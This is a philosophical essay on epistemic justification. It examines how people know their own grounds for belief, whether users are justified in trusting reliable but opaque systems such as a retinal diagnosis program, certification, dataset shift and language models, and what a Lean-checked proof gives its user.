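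Korcz describes a clear case in which a person does replace one ground with another. Someone believes that Pablo Neruda was a great poet because he was a revolutionary and all great poets are revolutionaries. He later sees that this argument is invalid, but he has also come to believe that all Nobel laureates in literature are great poets, and that Neruda won the prize. He still accepts all his old premises, and his belief never wavers, but he now holds it for a different reason. A practical way to distinguish him from the juror is to ask whether he would start to doubt his belief if he learned that Neruda never won the prize. If he would, his belief rested at least partly on the new argument. The test isn't perfect, since someone with two independent grounds could lose either without doubting.

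### How well do people know their own grounds?

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often can't observe what influenced them, which would make it hard to sort later arguments into these kinds. They reviewed experiments in which psychologists changed people's behaviour and also asked them about their feelings and motives. In 21 of the experiments they list, what the affected people said did not differ significantly from what the comparison group said. In six others, the effect on behaviour was more statistically reliable than the effect on what people said. They list four exceptions.

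In one of these experiments, Valins and Ray showed slides to people who were afraid of snakes. Some slides showed snakes, and others showed the word "shock" and were followed by an electric shock. The subjects also heard sounds that they took to be their own heartbeat, which sped up for the shock slides but never for the snakes. They later went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sounds but believed they were meaningless noise. But when asked directly how frightened they were of snakes, their answers did not indicate that they had become less afraid.

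An experiment by Bem and McConnell bears more directly on belief. They had people write essays against their own opinions, while making them feel they had freely chosen to. People who do this tend to move towards the view they defended. When asked what their opinions had been a week earlier, those whose opinions had moved gave their current ones, while a control group remembered its earlier opinions accurately. Someone who doesn't realise that her opinion has changed is unlikely to say correctly what changed it.

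Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own responses largely from general ideas about what causes what. In their view, these explanations are right when the real influence was noticeable and plausible, and wrong when it was not. Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson's article never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that several studies by Nisbett and his associates used unsuitable statistical tests. A reanalysis of one of these studies found clear evidence that people did have access to their own processes. The critics recommended asking *when* people have such access instead of whether they have it. In the 1980s other psychologists defended verbal reports as a rich source of data, to be combined with other kinds of evidence. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, called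 Nisbett and Wilson's article perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but knew of no experimental programme continuing its work.

Their group had by then found a way to catch individuals giving reasons that couldn't have been their original ones. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face in each pair that they found more attractive. The experimenter sometimes slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked why the participant had chosen it. For three of the pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the photograph that the participant had *not* chosen.

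Participants immediately noticed only 46 of the 354 switches, or 13 per cent. Counting every later sign of detection raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent. The similarity of the two faces made no difference to how often participants noticed. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a switch found those explanations just as detailed, emotional and confident as the others. Some participants cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others cited features that only their original choice had, such as her smile when the face in front of them was solemn.

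Participants might have noticed the switch but been too polite to say so, though Johansson told the British Psychological Society's *Digest* that interviews afterwards had ruled this out. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010), a later study by the same group, found the same effect with jam and tea. Shoppers chose between two samples, the experimenters secretly switched the contents, and the shoppers then tried their choice again and explained it. They detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple jam and bitter grapefruit.

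These findings give us reason to doubt that a fluent, sincere explanation reveals a person's original ground, but they don't show that such explanations are usually false. The card trick creates a situation, rare in ordinary life, in which any explanation that fits the picture must be wrong about the past. Johansson and colleagues say that their results support no conclusion about the mechanism, so the errors might come from memory as much as from self-observation.

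The studies show even less about justification. Finding a face attractive isn't a belief that needs evidence, and someone can have a good ground for a belief but misdescribe it. For example, a birdwatcher might recognise a species by its flight but tell her friends that she recognised it by the colour of its wings. Her explanation would be false, but her belief may still be justified. A reliabilist would say that it is justified if her way of recognising birds is reliable.

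An explanation can also be wrong about the past and yet introduce a new ground. A participant who says "I chose her because of her earrings" is mistaken if the woman she chose wore none. But she may now find this face attractive because of the earrings, and Leite could say that she has just committed herself to that reason. We can't tell from the experiment whether she has, since it doesn't test whether her opinion would change without the earrings.

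### Does justification require basing at all?

If people are often wrong about their grounds, a basing requirement can make it hard for them to know whether they are justified. Jonathan Schaffer imagines an extreme case, a *debasing demon* that leaves people with true beliefs and good reasons but makes them hold the beliefs on bad grounds without realising it. Internalists who think justification must be open to reflection have particular reason to worry, because reflection would not reveal what the demon had done.

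Paul Silva, in *Does Doxastic Justification Have a Basing Requirement?*, argues that philosophers have accepted the requirement with too little support. They usually rely on cases like that of two jurors who follow a trial closely and hear enough evidence to show that Mr. Mansour is guilty. Miss Knowit believes he is guilty because of this evidence, while Miss Not believes it because he looks suspicious. Something is clearly wrong with Miss Not, and philosophers usually explain this by saying that her belief isn't justified.

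Silva compares Miss Not to Sam, who saves a child from certain death only because he knows that the child's survival will make someone else suffer. Sam's motive is appalling, but he is surely permitted to save the child. We criticise him and his reasons without concluding that the act was wrong. If a justified belief is one that a person is permitted to hold, we can treat Miss Not in the same way. Her belief is justified because she has good evidence for it, but she deserves no credit for holding it. She also lacks knowledge, which Silva agrees requires proper basing. This may be because someone who relies on suspicious looks could easily have been wrong.

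Silva claims only that this explanation is as reasonable as the usual one. He admits that some theories entail a basing requirement, including a simple reliabilism on which only the reliable process that caused a belief can justify it. An opponent can also question the comparison, because Sam's act is over once the child is safe, whereas Miss Not has to keep managing her belief as new evidence comes in. If Mansour's lawyer refuted the case against him, Miss Not would still believe him guilty, because he would look just as suspicious as before.

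Norman's case raises the same doubt. On Silva's view, Norman's belief that the President is in New York becomes justified when he sees the broadcast, provided that he then has good enough reasons for it, even if he pays no attention to those reasons and would have stayed just as certain if the President had appeared live from Chicago. It is easy to agree that Norman now *has* a justification for this belief, but much harder to agree that he holds it in a justified way.

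## Are users justified in accepting reliable but unexplained outputs?

Norman's clairvoyance is fictional, but many people now get accurate information from sources they don't understand. A system is *opaque* if its users cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Suppose an eye clinic's program takes a photograph of a patient's retina and outputs "disease" or "no disease" without giving reasons. Three nurses believe its output about a patient. Omar believes whatever appears on the screen. Lena has read about a trial that compared the program's outputs with specialists' diagnoses. Ruth has seen no figures but knows that an independent body has certified the program for clinics like hers.

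Unlike Norman, all three nurses could mention a ground, the word on the screen. They differ in what reason they have to think the word is a sign of disease.

| Nurse | Reliabilism | Internalism | Mixed views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar, who simply believes | Justified if his way of forming the belief is reliable and he has no defeater | Unjustified, since he has no reason to trust the program | Justified for Alston if the output is an adequate ground; at most animal knowledge for Sosa |
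| Lena, who knows the test record | Justified if her premises are justified and her inference is conditionally reliable | Justified if the record supports the output well enough | Justified for Alston on the same condition as Omar; possibly reflective knowledge for Sosa |
| Ruth, who relies on certification | As for Lena | Justified if she has good reason to trust the certifier | As for Lena |

Omar may be less justified than the reliabilist column suggests. He would have believed a worthless program just as readily, so the generality problem applies to him. His process may be reliable if it is *believing this program*, but it probably isn't if it is *believing whatever a screen shows*. As an adult, he also presumably knows that some programs work badly, which may give him a defeater. Using the program isn't a basic method for him, since he does it by reading a screen, so on Schechter's account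 he needs an independent reason to trust it, as Ines does with her thermometer. He may have one, because clinics don't usually buy worthless equipment, but then he has a weak version of Ruth's argument and no longer simply believes the program.

### Right about 95 per cent of the time

Whether the program is reliable depends on which outputs one counts. Suppose it flags 90 per cent of patients who have the disease (its *sensitivity*) and clears 95 per cent of those who don't (its *specificity*). The table shows the results for 10,000 patients at a screening clinic, where 1 per cent have the disease, and at a specialist clinic, where 20 per cent do.

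| | Screening clinic | Specialist clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 2,000 |
| Ill patients flagged | 90 | 1,800 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 495 | 400 |
| All outputs that are true | 9,495 of 10,000 (95%) | 9,400 of 10,000 (94%) |
| "Disease" outputs that are true | 90 of 585 (15%) | 1,800 of 2,200 (82%) |
| "No disease" outputs that are true | 9,405 of 9,415 (99.9%) | 7,600 of 7,800 (97%) |

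If *p* is the proportion of patients who have the disease, the probability that a flagged patient has it is

0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)).

At the screening clinic, a reliabilist should judge the belief that a patient has the disease by the reliability of the program's "disease" outputs alone, not by its overall accuracy. The program is right about 95 per cent of the time, but a flagged patient is more than five times as likely not to have the disease as to have it. If overall accuracy were enough, Omar would still be justified in believing that she has it. A program that output "no disease" for everybody would be even more accurate, with 99 per cent of its outputs true, much as Adler's Smith does well by stamping every widget "OK". Judged by the relevant outputs, Omar is unjustified in believing that a flagged patient at this clinic is ill, but he may be justified in believing that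 a cleared patient is healthy.

Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering users like Omar. He notes that nearly all machine learning systems are unreliable if one counts every possible input. One program recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but misclassified 97 per cent of possible poses, and took an overturned school bus for a snowplough. Yet people can surely learn something from such a program when they show it ordinary photographs. Buijsman therefore measures reliability over a smaller range of inputs similar to the actual one and beliefs with similar content. Another program, which classified faces by gender, was right about 99 per cent of the time for white men but only 65.3 per cent of the time for the group on which it was least accurate. On Buijsman's account, a user could be justified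 in believing its output about one face and unjustified about the next, without noticing any difference.

Requiring similar content gives the right result at the screening clinic, but requiring similar inputs isn't enough. Suppose two patients have identical photographs, one at the screening clinic and the other at the specialist clinic, and the program flags both. The second patient is much more likely to be ill, but Buijsman measures similarity by comparing inputs, regardless of where people use the system, so his measure doesn't distinguish the two outputs. One could count only patients at the same clinic, but that brings back the circumstances of use he wanted to leave out.

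Buijsman also includes cases in which the program *should* have produced the belief but didn't. At the specialist clinic, this adds the 200 ill patients whom the program missed, which lowers its score from 82 per cent to 75 per cent (1,800 out of 2,400). Missed cases matter greatly to patients, but it is less clear that they affect whether a nurse may believe a positive result. A program that flagged only 40 of every 100 ill patients, and no healthy ones, would score 40 per cent even though every positive result was correct.

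### An argument about the source

Lena, who works at the specialist clinic, can offer a *track-record argument*:

1. The program has flagged this patient.
2. At clinics like this one, 82 per cent of the patients it flags have the disease.
3. So this patient probably has the disease.

A specialist who sees leaking blood vessels in the photograph has an argument with premises about the patient's eye. Lena's premises are only about the program, and she might not know what the disease looks like. But the definition of an adequate argument doesn't require premises about the subject matter. Ines's argument is of the same kind, since it relies on the thermometer's accuracy and not on what makes a room warm. If 82 per cent is too low for Lena to believe outright that the patient is ill, the problem is the size of the figure, and she wouldn't have it at 99.9 per cent.

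The program responds to this patient's retina, whereas the odds of a lottery are the same for every ticket. This difference answers a possible objection that Lena's evidence is merely statistical, like the evidence that a ticket will lose. Lena is closer to Adler's Jones, who tests each widget with a fallible detector.

Lena's second premise is harder to justify than it looks. In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain what a test record guarantees. Developers use some of their data to choose a program and set the rest aside to test it. If they never look at the test data while choosing, and the test cases are a random sample of the cases the program will meet, its success rate in the test is probably close to its true accuracy. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, puts a number on this. For a test with *N* cases, the probability that the two differ by at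 least *ε* is at most

2e^(−2*Nε*²).

With 10,000 cases, the probability of a difference of two percentage points or more is below one in a thousand. With 1,000 cases, the formula guarantees only that this probability is at most about 0.9. If the researchers ran the larger trial at the screening clinic, it would still include only about 100 ill patients, so they could estimate the program's sensitivity with much less certainty than its overall accuracy.

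The guarantee applies before anyone draws the sample, and an unlucky sample can still be misleading. It also doesn't cover patients who differ from those in the trial. Grote and colleagues give the example of programs that learn to classify medical images by the annotations in the margins. Such a program might pass a test on images from the same hospital and fail elsewhere. So Lena's argument depends heavily on the phrase "at clinics like this one", and she needs some reason to think that her clinic is like the one in the trial in the ways that matter.

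A record also has to come from checks that don't rely on the program. Otherwise Lena would be bootstrapping, like Roxanne with her fuel gauge. At a clinic, specialists can provide such checks. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) considers a field where nobody can go and look. Astronomers reconstruct images of black holes from sparse and noisy radio data, which fit many very different images. Machine learning could speed up the work, and the paper argues that astronomers can establish that such a method is reliable without being able to explain its outputs. But Doboszewski and Elder would trust it only where other methods independently check the results. They are more worried about existing simulations of the hot plasma around the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, because nobody fully understands how these simulations succeed or fail. If astronomers trained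 a new method on them, it could reproduce their errors, so its agreement with them would not be an independent check.

### Computational reliabilism

Philosophers of science encountered Omar's problem in computer simulations before machine learning. Paul Humphreys defined a process as *epistemically opaque* to a person at a time if she doesn't then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. In *Grounds for trust* (2018), Durán and Formanek interpret these elements as the steps of a justification, so a process is opaque to someone who can't access and check every step. A programmer who understands her computer's circuits could justify every step by which it displays "hello world", but nobody could do that for most scientific simulations. If justification required checking every step, nobody would be justified in believing the results of those simulations.

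Durán and Formanek reply with *computational reliabilism*, a version of Goldman's theory. A person's belief about the results of a simulation is justified if it comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one whose results are trustworthy most of the time. They name four sources of reliability:

- *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that the code correctly solves the equations of the model. Validation compares the results with measurements of the real world.
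- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers check whether different models give the same result. In one example, they compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people, and the other used data about population and movement.
- *A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.* Methods that have worked tend to survive, and programmers learn to avoid those that have failed.
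- *Expert knowledge.* Durán and Formanek consider this a rather weak source on its own, because an expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic.

Simple reliabilism can't explain why scientists take so much trouble over these checks, since a belief from a reliable simulation would be justified without them. Durán and Formanek therefore divide the theory into two steps. At the first, a person can justifiably believe the results of a reliable simulation, even if she can't show that it is reliable. At the second, a researcher who thinks that a checking procedure is reliable must give reasons for thinking so. This restores, for the checks alone, the principle that a method yields justified beliefs only if the method is itself justified. For instance, a simulation of how cities become segregated may need random starting positions, so its results are worthless if the program that generates those positions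 isn't random enough. Someone has to check that program, and then check the checking procedure. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain ends.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning. On his view, a user is justified in accepting an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. He contrasts this with the view that she is justified only if someone shows how the algorithm reached the output and she has reason to accept that account. He replaces the four sources with three types of *reliability indicator*. The first is technical performance, such as accuracy, good data and proper handling of errors. The second is scientific practice, which includes building the relevant theories and expert knowledge into the algorithm. The third is what Durán calls the social construction of reliability, in which scientists and others debate,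 test and replicate the outputs before accepting them.

Durán's main example is a program that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, including about 1,120 of people with no convictions. Durán reports an accuracy of about 95 per cent. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the program, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so it had evidently found some real pattern in the photographs. Durán still denies that this output could justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal. Crime is a matter of law and society, and the program used nothing that criminologists know about it. The program does well on the first type of indicator but badly on the second.

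Most people will agree with Durán about the program, but a simpler explanation needs no second type of indicator. The 95 per cent figure is really an *area under the curve* of 0.954. This is the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen criminal's photograph above a randomly chosen non-criminal's, not the proportion of faces it classifies correctly. About two-fifths of the photographs showed people who were wanted or convicted, probably a far larger share than in an ordinary crowd, so most of the people the program flagged in a crowd could be innocent, as at the screening clinic. The program may also have detected differences between the photographs rather than the faces, although Wu and Zhang tried to rule this out. A reliabilist can therefore reject the program because nobody has shown that it is reliable where people would use it. Criminology might help to explain why it isn't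 reliable there.

### What the indicators do

Durán's definition leaves it unclear whether the indicators make an output justified or are only evidence that it is. The definition requires a reliable algorithm to produce true outputs most of the time, but it also requires that, to this end, people have specified, coded and maintained the algorithm using the indicators. Suppose a student typing at random happens to produce an exact copy of the eye clinic's program. The copy gives the same outputs and has the same tendency to be right. Omar is as justified in believing the copy as the original under the first requirement, but not under the second, because nobody developed the copy properly.

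Durán's own examples suggest that the indicators play a more ordinary role. In 2020, researchers used a system called BenevolentAI to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for Covid-19. Other scientists warned that it might weaken some patients' defences against viruses, and the researchers accepted limits on when to rely on the system. Durán counts this debate as an indicator. It couldn't change how often the system's earlier outputs had been true, but it gave people evidence about when to trust them. It could also lead developers to improve the system, making later outputs more reliable. Neither effect requires the indicators to justify a belief in some further way. On this interpretation, the accidental copy is as good as the original, but someone who knew where it came from would have no reason to trust it before testing it.

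If the indicators are evidence, someone has to possess that evidence, but it may not have to be the user. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, interpret computational reliabilism as a hybrid theory, which requires both a reliable process and reasons to think it reliable. The 2018 wording also allows a narrower interpretation, on which only a researcher who vouches for a check must give reasons. Omar could then be justified even if only the developers can defend the program. But Schmidt and Blatt ask how responsible people should decide which systems to trust, and the program's reliability doesn't help Omar decide unless he has some information about it, just as Norman's reliability didn't help him.

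Grote and colleagues suspect that the theory assumes what it is supposed to provide. Expert acceptance and proper use are signs of reliability only if the experts in a field already know how to judge such systems. But machine learning often unsettles the standards for judging them. Judges, for example, disagree about how far they should rely on a program's estimate that a defendant will reoffend. This is a good objection to the third type of indicator in new fields, but it has less force against a trial with a clear outcome, such as whether patients turn out to have a disease.

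A different objection, from Humphreys, is that outrageous errors count against an algorithm's reliability even if they are too rare to affect its success rate. Durán (2025) tries to answer this objection in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*. Suppose that the eye program sometimes outputs "disease" for a photograph of a carpet. If nobody at the clinic photographs carpets, this doesn't lower the proportion of flagged patients who are ill. But the error can still be a defeater, because it suggests that the program isn't responding to what doctors look for, and so gives Lena a reason to doubt that her figure will hold for unusual patients.

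### Ruth's certificate

Few users could evaluate a trial, let alone check how the developers split their data. Schmidt and Blatt therefore think that lay users, and often experts, should base their trust on certifiers, institutions that test systems against acknowledged standards under scrutiny from expert groups. Ruth's argument is that the certifier is trustworthy and has found the program reliable at clinics like this one, so the program's outputs here are probably true. This argument has one more step than Lena's, and each step adds some risk. If Ruth can be 95 per cent confident that the certificate is sound, and 82 per cent of flagged patients are ill when it is, her confidence that this patient is ill can be at least 0.95 × 0.82, or about 78 per cent.

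For certification, Schmidt and Blatt require developers to give the certifier a *construction model*, which lists the main design choices and components, the problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them. Even opaque systems therefore need some transparency, but the certifier can meet this requirement on Ruth's behalf. The public must also be free to expose a certifier's misconduct, so Schmidt and Blatt limit their claim to liberal democracies.

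The certifier has to examine the users too. Schmidt and Blatt argue that the whole process leading to a person's belief must be reliable, and that this process varies from person to person. A robot's display might read "door, 100%". A novice will conclude that a door is certainly ahead, but someone who has worked with the system knows that such scores can be wrong and will look again. Their main example is a rescue robot that maps radiation for the police. The map works for radiation from solid objects, but not for a laboratory with contaminated air, and strong gamma rays can hide alpha or beta rays. A police officer who doesn't know this may form false beliefs from a map that is working as designed. So a certificate for the robot is of little use to her unless it also covers her training.

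Certificates also have to be local. Durán mentions Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It did well in the American market, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to what local doctors thought best. He concludes that a system can be reliable in one place and not in another. The comparison is weaker evidence than Lena's trial, because it measured agreement with doctors and didn't establish who was right. Ruth would still be unwise to rely on a certificate from another country without knowing whether patients and treatments there are similar.

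Certification doesn't give Ruth privileged grounds, since she still relies on premises about an institution. She probably knows little about this certifier and trusts it because similar bodies have seldom been involved in scandals. If that reason isn't good enough, most people's beliefs about medicine and engineering are unjustified too. Alston made much the same point about trust in experts.

### After the test

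A program can become less reliable after it has passed its test. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes how *dataset shift*, a mismatch between the data used to develop a system and the data it now receives, can lower the system's performance. For example, a celebrity's diagnosis might prompt many more people to see a doctor about the same condition. If this doubled the number of patients at Lena's clinic without adding any who have the disease, the proportion with the disease would fall from 20 to 10 per cent, and the proportion of flagged patients who have it would fall from 82 to 67 per cent. The program wouldn't have changed, and it would look the same to Lena.

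Reliabilists and internalists now disagree about Lena as they disagreed about Renée. Her second premise has become false, but until she has reason to suspect this, her beliefs are as reasonable from her point of view as before. A reliabilist whose threshold lies between 67 and 82 per cent, however, will say that she is no longer justified. In practice, someone has to keep checking that the system is still reliable. Smart, James and colleagues (2020) think that people implicitly adopt reliabilism when they use machine learning. In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, they warn that anyone who does so should regularly check that a system still fits the population it serves.

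Developers often respond to dataset shift by updating the system, which causes further problems. A doctor who enters the same symptoms before and after an update may get two different diagnoses, and she can't assume that the newer one is right. If two hospitals update their copies separately, the copies may also diverge. Hatherley uses the term *update opacity* for cases where even experts can't tell why the new version's output differs from the old one's.

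An update can make a program more accurate and still disrupt the habits of people who have learned when to trust the old version. Suppose the old version is right about 90 of 100 patients and the new one about 94, but all six of the new version's errors are on patients the old version got right. Its *compatibility score*, the share of the old version's successes that the new version preserves, is then 84/90, or 93 per cent. Users who had learned to trust the program with such patients will now be wrong about six of them. Hatherley cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues (2019), who found that updates could sharply reduce the accuracy of people working with a system, though their accuracy recovered as they learned how the new version behaved.

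So people can learn from experience when to rely on a system they don't understand, but this takes time and their knowledge can go out of date. They seem to be worse at recognising unfamiliar cases in which they should rely on it less. Buijsman cites two studies from 2021 when discussing a simple model that predicts house prices. The model can do better than people on the kinds of house it was trained on and worse on other kinds, but users who didn't know how such models work relied on it more for the unfamiliar houses. This is evidence against leaving users like Omar to find a system's limits by themselves. However, the experiments predate ChatGPT's release in 2022, and people who use such systems every day may behave differently.

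### When a specialist disagrees

Suppose the program flags a patient at Lena's clinic, but a specialist examines the photograph and finds no disease. Computational reliabilism seems to imply that Lena should believe whichever is more reliable. Hatherley objects that people often don't know which is more reliable. The program might do better than doctors across the whole population but worse for local patients or for a particular minority, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison over the others.

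Even if Lena knows which is more reliable, that isn't enough. Suppose that the specialist's sensitivity and specificity are both 90 per cent, so that the program, at 94 per cent, is right more often. If their errors are independent, the probability that the patient is ill, given that the program flags her and the specialist clears her, is

(0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.018/0.054 ≈ 0.33.

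Lena should therefore think that the patient is probably healthy. The program is more reliable than the specialist, but the specialist's opinion and the fact that most patients at the clinic are healthy together outweigh the program's output.

This calculation depends on the errors being independent, and an argument about the source does little to show that they are. The same blurred photographs might mislead both the program and the specialist. Or the program might have found a real sign of disease that no specialist can see, in which case the specialist's failure to see anything abnormal shouldn't count for much. If Lena knew what the program had responded to, she could begin to decide between these possibilities. She could also ask the specialist why she cleared the patient, but she can't question the program. So a track record can justify a belief when it is the only evidence, without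 showing how to combine that belief with other evidence. A trial that recorded the outcomes whenever the program and the specialists disagreed would answer much of this question without explaining any output.

### Acting on an output

A belief can be justified even if acting on it would be wrong. Smart and colleagues accept that reliabilism may justify believing the outputs of an unexplained system, but argue that decisions with serious consequences for people also need *moral* justification. Their example is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a prisoner is to commit another crime. A prisoner who stays in jail longer because of a high score can't tell the program about circumstances that should have lowered it. Smart and colleagues think people must be able to contest such a decision and hold someone accountable for it, and that reliability doesn't ensure either. They recommend surrounding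 the system with a "wrapper" of human procedures that makes both possible.

This objection doesn't show that the judge's belief about the risk is unjustified, since the prisoner would have a right to a hearing even if the score were perfectly accurate. But letting him contest the decision also has an epistemic benefit. He may know that he has since found work or that his file contains someone else's conviction. Either fact could be a defeater, and a judge who never lets him speak will not learn of it.

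Schmidt and Blatt make a stronger claim, that the stakes can affect whether the belief itself is justified. Philosophers often illustrate this with someone who remembers that her bank opens on Saturdays. She seems to know that it will be open tomorrow if being wrong would only mean a small fine, but not if it would mean disaster. If this is right, an output that is true 82 per cent of the time might justify Lena in believing that a patient is ill when the next step is a harmless examination, but not when it is surgery. Someone who thinks that stakes affect only what we may do can say that Lena's belief is equally justified in both cases but isn't a good enough reason to operate. Both sides would tell her to get more evidence before surgery.

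### Language models

A program that does one job at one clinic can have a useful track record. But a chatbot answers questions about almost anything, so its overall success rate is a poor guide to whether any particular answer is correct. Someone who has checked a hundred of its recipes has little evidence about whether it gives correct drug doses.

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues on internalist grounds against relying on language models without checking them. Hila borrows Sosa's notion of reflective knowledge, which someone has of Pythagoras's theorem if they understand its proof, but not if they only look it up in a reliable source. According to Hila, the language models of the time reliably passed on information that people had already justified, but had no access to the reasons for it. Hila is less confident that they were reliable in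 every respect, because they sometimes produced plausible falsehoods.

A language model's user may have reasons to accept its output even if the model has none for producing it. A thermometer has no reasons either, but Ines is justified in relying on one. Hila allows for this, arguing that nobody can check everything, so people have a duty to apply the highest standards in their own field and to assess the reliability of their sources elsewhere. A commuter may cross a bridge without understanding the engineering, provided the engineers understood it. By this standard, Lena and Ruth have done their duty, since eye disease isn't their field, but Omar hasn't.

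Hila's more serious worry is that the engineers will start to behave like commuters. Each specialist at the eye clinic might reasonably trust the program, because it is right more often than she is. But if they all do so for long enough, they may lose the ability to diagnose the disease from a photograph. The next time the program or the patients change, the clinic would have fewer people who could run the trial Lena's argument depends on, or tell Ruth's certifier that something was wrong.

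## Does a machine-checked proof give its user an argument?

An opaque system can sometimes supply a complete argument along with its answer. Suppose an AI model writes a proof of a theorem, and a separate program checks every step. Maya, a mathematician, hasn't read the proof but believes the theorem because she knows the proof passed. She could read every step, whereas Lena cannot find out why the eye program flagged her patient. It is unclear whether an argument that Maya could read, but hasn't, can justify her belief.

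### What a proof checker does

Lean is a *proof assistant*, a program for writing mathematics in a formal language that a computer can check. A person or an AI model writes definitions, such as what a prime number is, and uses them to state the theorem. They then write a proof, often with help from search programs that fill in routine steps. Lean turns the proof into one long expression in which every step is explicit. A small part of Lean called the *kernel* then checks that each step follows by a fixed set of rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

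The kernel is the core that users have to trust. The model may have found the proof by guesswork, and the search programs may have bugs, but the kernel will reject a bad step from either. A bug in the kernel could let a false theorem through. But the kernel is small enough for experts to read in full, and some have written independent checkers that recheck the same proofs.

Lean also avoids Achilles's mistake about modus ponens. In Lean, a proof of "if *p* then *q*" is a function that turns any proof of *p* into a proof of *q*. The kernel checks that this function and a proof of *p* fit together, then accepts the result as a proof of *q*. The kernel needs no extra premise that *q* follows, because applying a function is an operation and not another line of the proof.

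Malmgren found it hard to say which unstated premises belong to Aya's argument about the umbrella. A Lean proof can't leave premises unstated, and supplying them all takes work. *Complexity and Lean* (Fortnow and Gasarch 2026) discusses a well-known proof about algorithms that use random bits. The proof requires *nᵏ*/2*ⁿ* to be less than 1, which is false for some short inputs, such as when *k* = 2 and *n* is 2, 3 or 4. People ignore these cases on paper, but a Lean proof has to cover them. The proof also assumes that a computer can do a certain simple calculation quickly, which is "painfully obviously true" but very complicated to prove in Lean.

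### What the user must still judge

If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms the proof uses. Maya should check which axioms those are, since Lean lets people add their own axioms and put a placeholder where a proof is missing. She can do this with a single command that lists everything a theorem assumes.

It is harder to judge whether the formal statement means what people take it to mean. For example, Lean's natural numbers include no negative numbers, so subtraction stops at zero and 3 − 5 is 0. "For all natural numbers *a* and *b*, *a* − *b* is at least 0" is therefore a theorem in Lean, although it is false as mathematicians would normally read it. The kernel can't detect such a misreading, because the proof is correct.

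Definitions also matter in the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI announced in October 2026. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of "true" and "false" to *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. It says that for some *c* > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2*ᶜⁿ* steps. According to Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, OpenAI found an algorithm whose running time, apart from a much smaller factor, is at most

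2^(O(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*))).

As *n* grows, log log *n* / √(log *n*) shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for every *c*. The ratio shrinks slowly, though. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1/2 when *n* is 2²⁵⁶ and still 1/16 when *n* is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶.

To state this result in Lean, someone has to define what an algorithm is and what counts as a step. A careless definition might let an algorithm call any function and count the call as one step. An algorithm could then solve 3-SAT in one step by calling the function that gives the right answer. There would be a short, correct proof that the "hypothesis" is false, but it would have no bearing on real computers. OpenAI's actual Lean proof differs from its paper in a subtler way, by giving a slightly weaker bound. The weaker bound still refutes the hypothesis, but someone who relies only on the kernel isn't yet justified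 in believing the paper's exact bound.

Maya can therefore argue as follows:

1. Lean's kernel accepted a proof of this formal statement.
2. The kernel accepts only correct proofs.
3. The formal statement says that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false.
4. So the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false.

Like Lena's track-record argument, this argument is about the source of a result, and it can be adequate. But it doesn't explain how to solve 3-SAT quickly. The Lean proof contains premises about that, but Maya has never considered most of them, so on the standard conception they aren't available to her.

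### Reasoning or experiment?

Philosophers first argued about such cases because of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by reducing it to 1,834 cases and checking them all by computer. They acknowledged that nobody could check the proof without a computer.

Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians' knowledge of the theorem depends on the premise that carefully written programs reliably output true claims. This is an empirical premise about equipment, so he concluded that their knowledge is empirical too. The slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind* quote his view that accepting the theorem means changing the sense of the word "proof". On this view, Maya has an argument for her belief, but it is empirical, like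 an astronomer's argument from the accuracy of a telescope.

An obvious reply is that long handwritten proofs also depend on something fallible, the mathematician's memory. Tyler Burge developed this reply in 1998. Partway through a proof, a mathematician may remember that she has already proved a lemma, and use it. Her premise is the lemma, not that she remembers proving it. Burge thinks she is entitled to rely on her memory without testing it, and that her knowledge of the theorem can still be *a priori*, meaning that it doesn't rest on evidence from experience. He said the same about Appel and Haken's program, which did what they would have done themselves, only faster. They could infer the theorem from its calculations without any premise about computers. They would lose this entitlement if they learned that the machine had malfunctioned, but Burge allows experience to defeat some *a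 priori* warrants, as *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013) explains.

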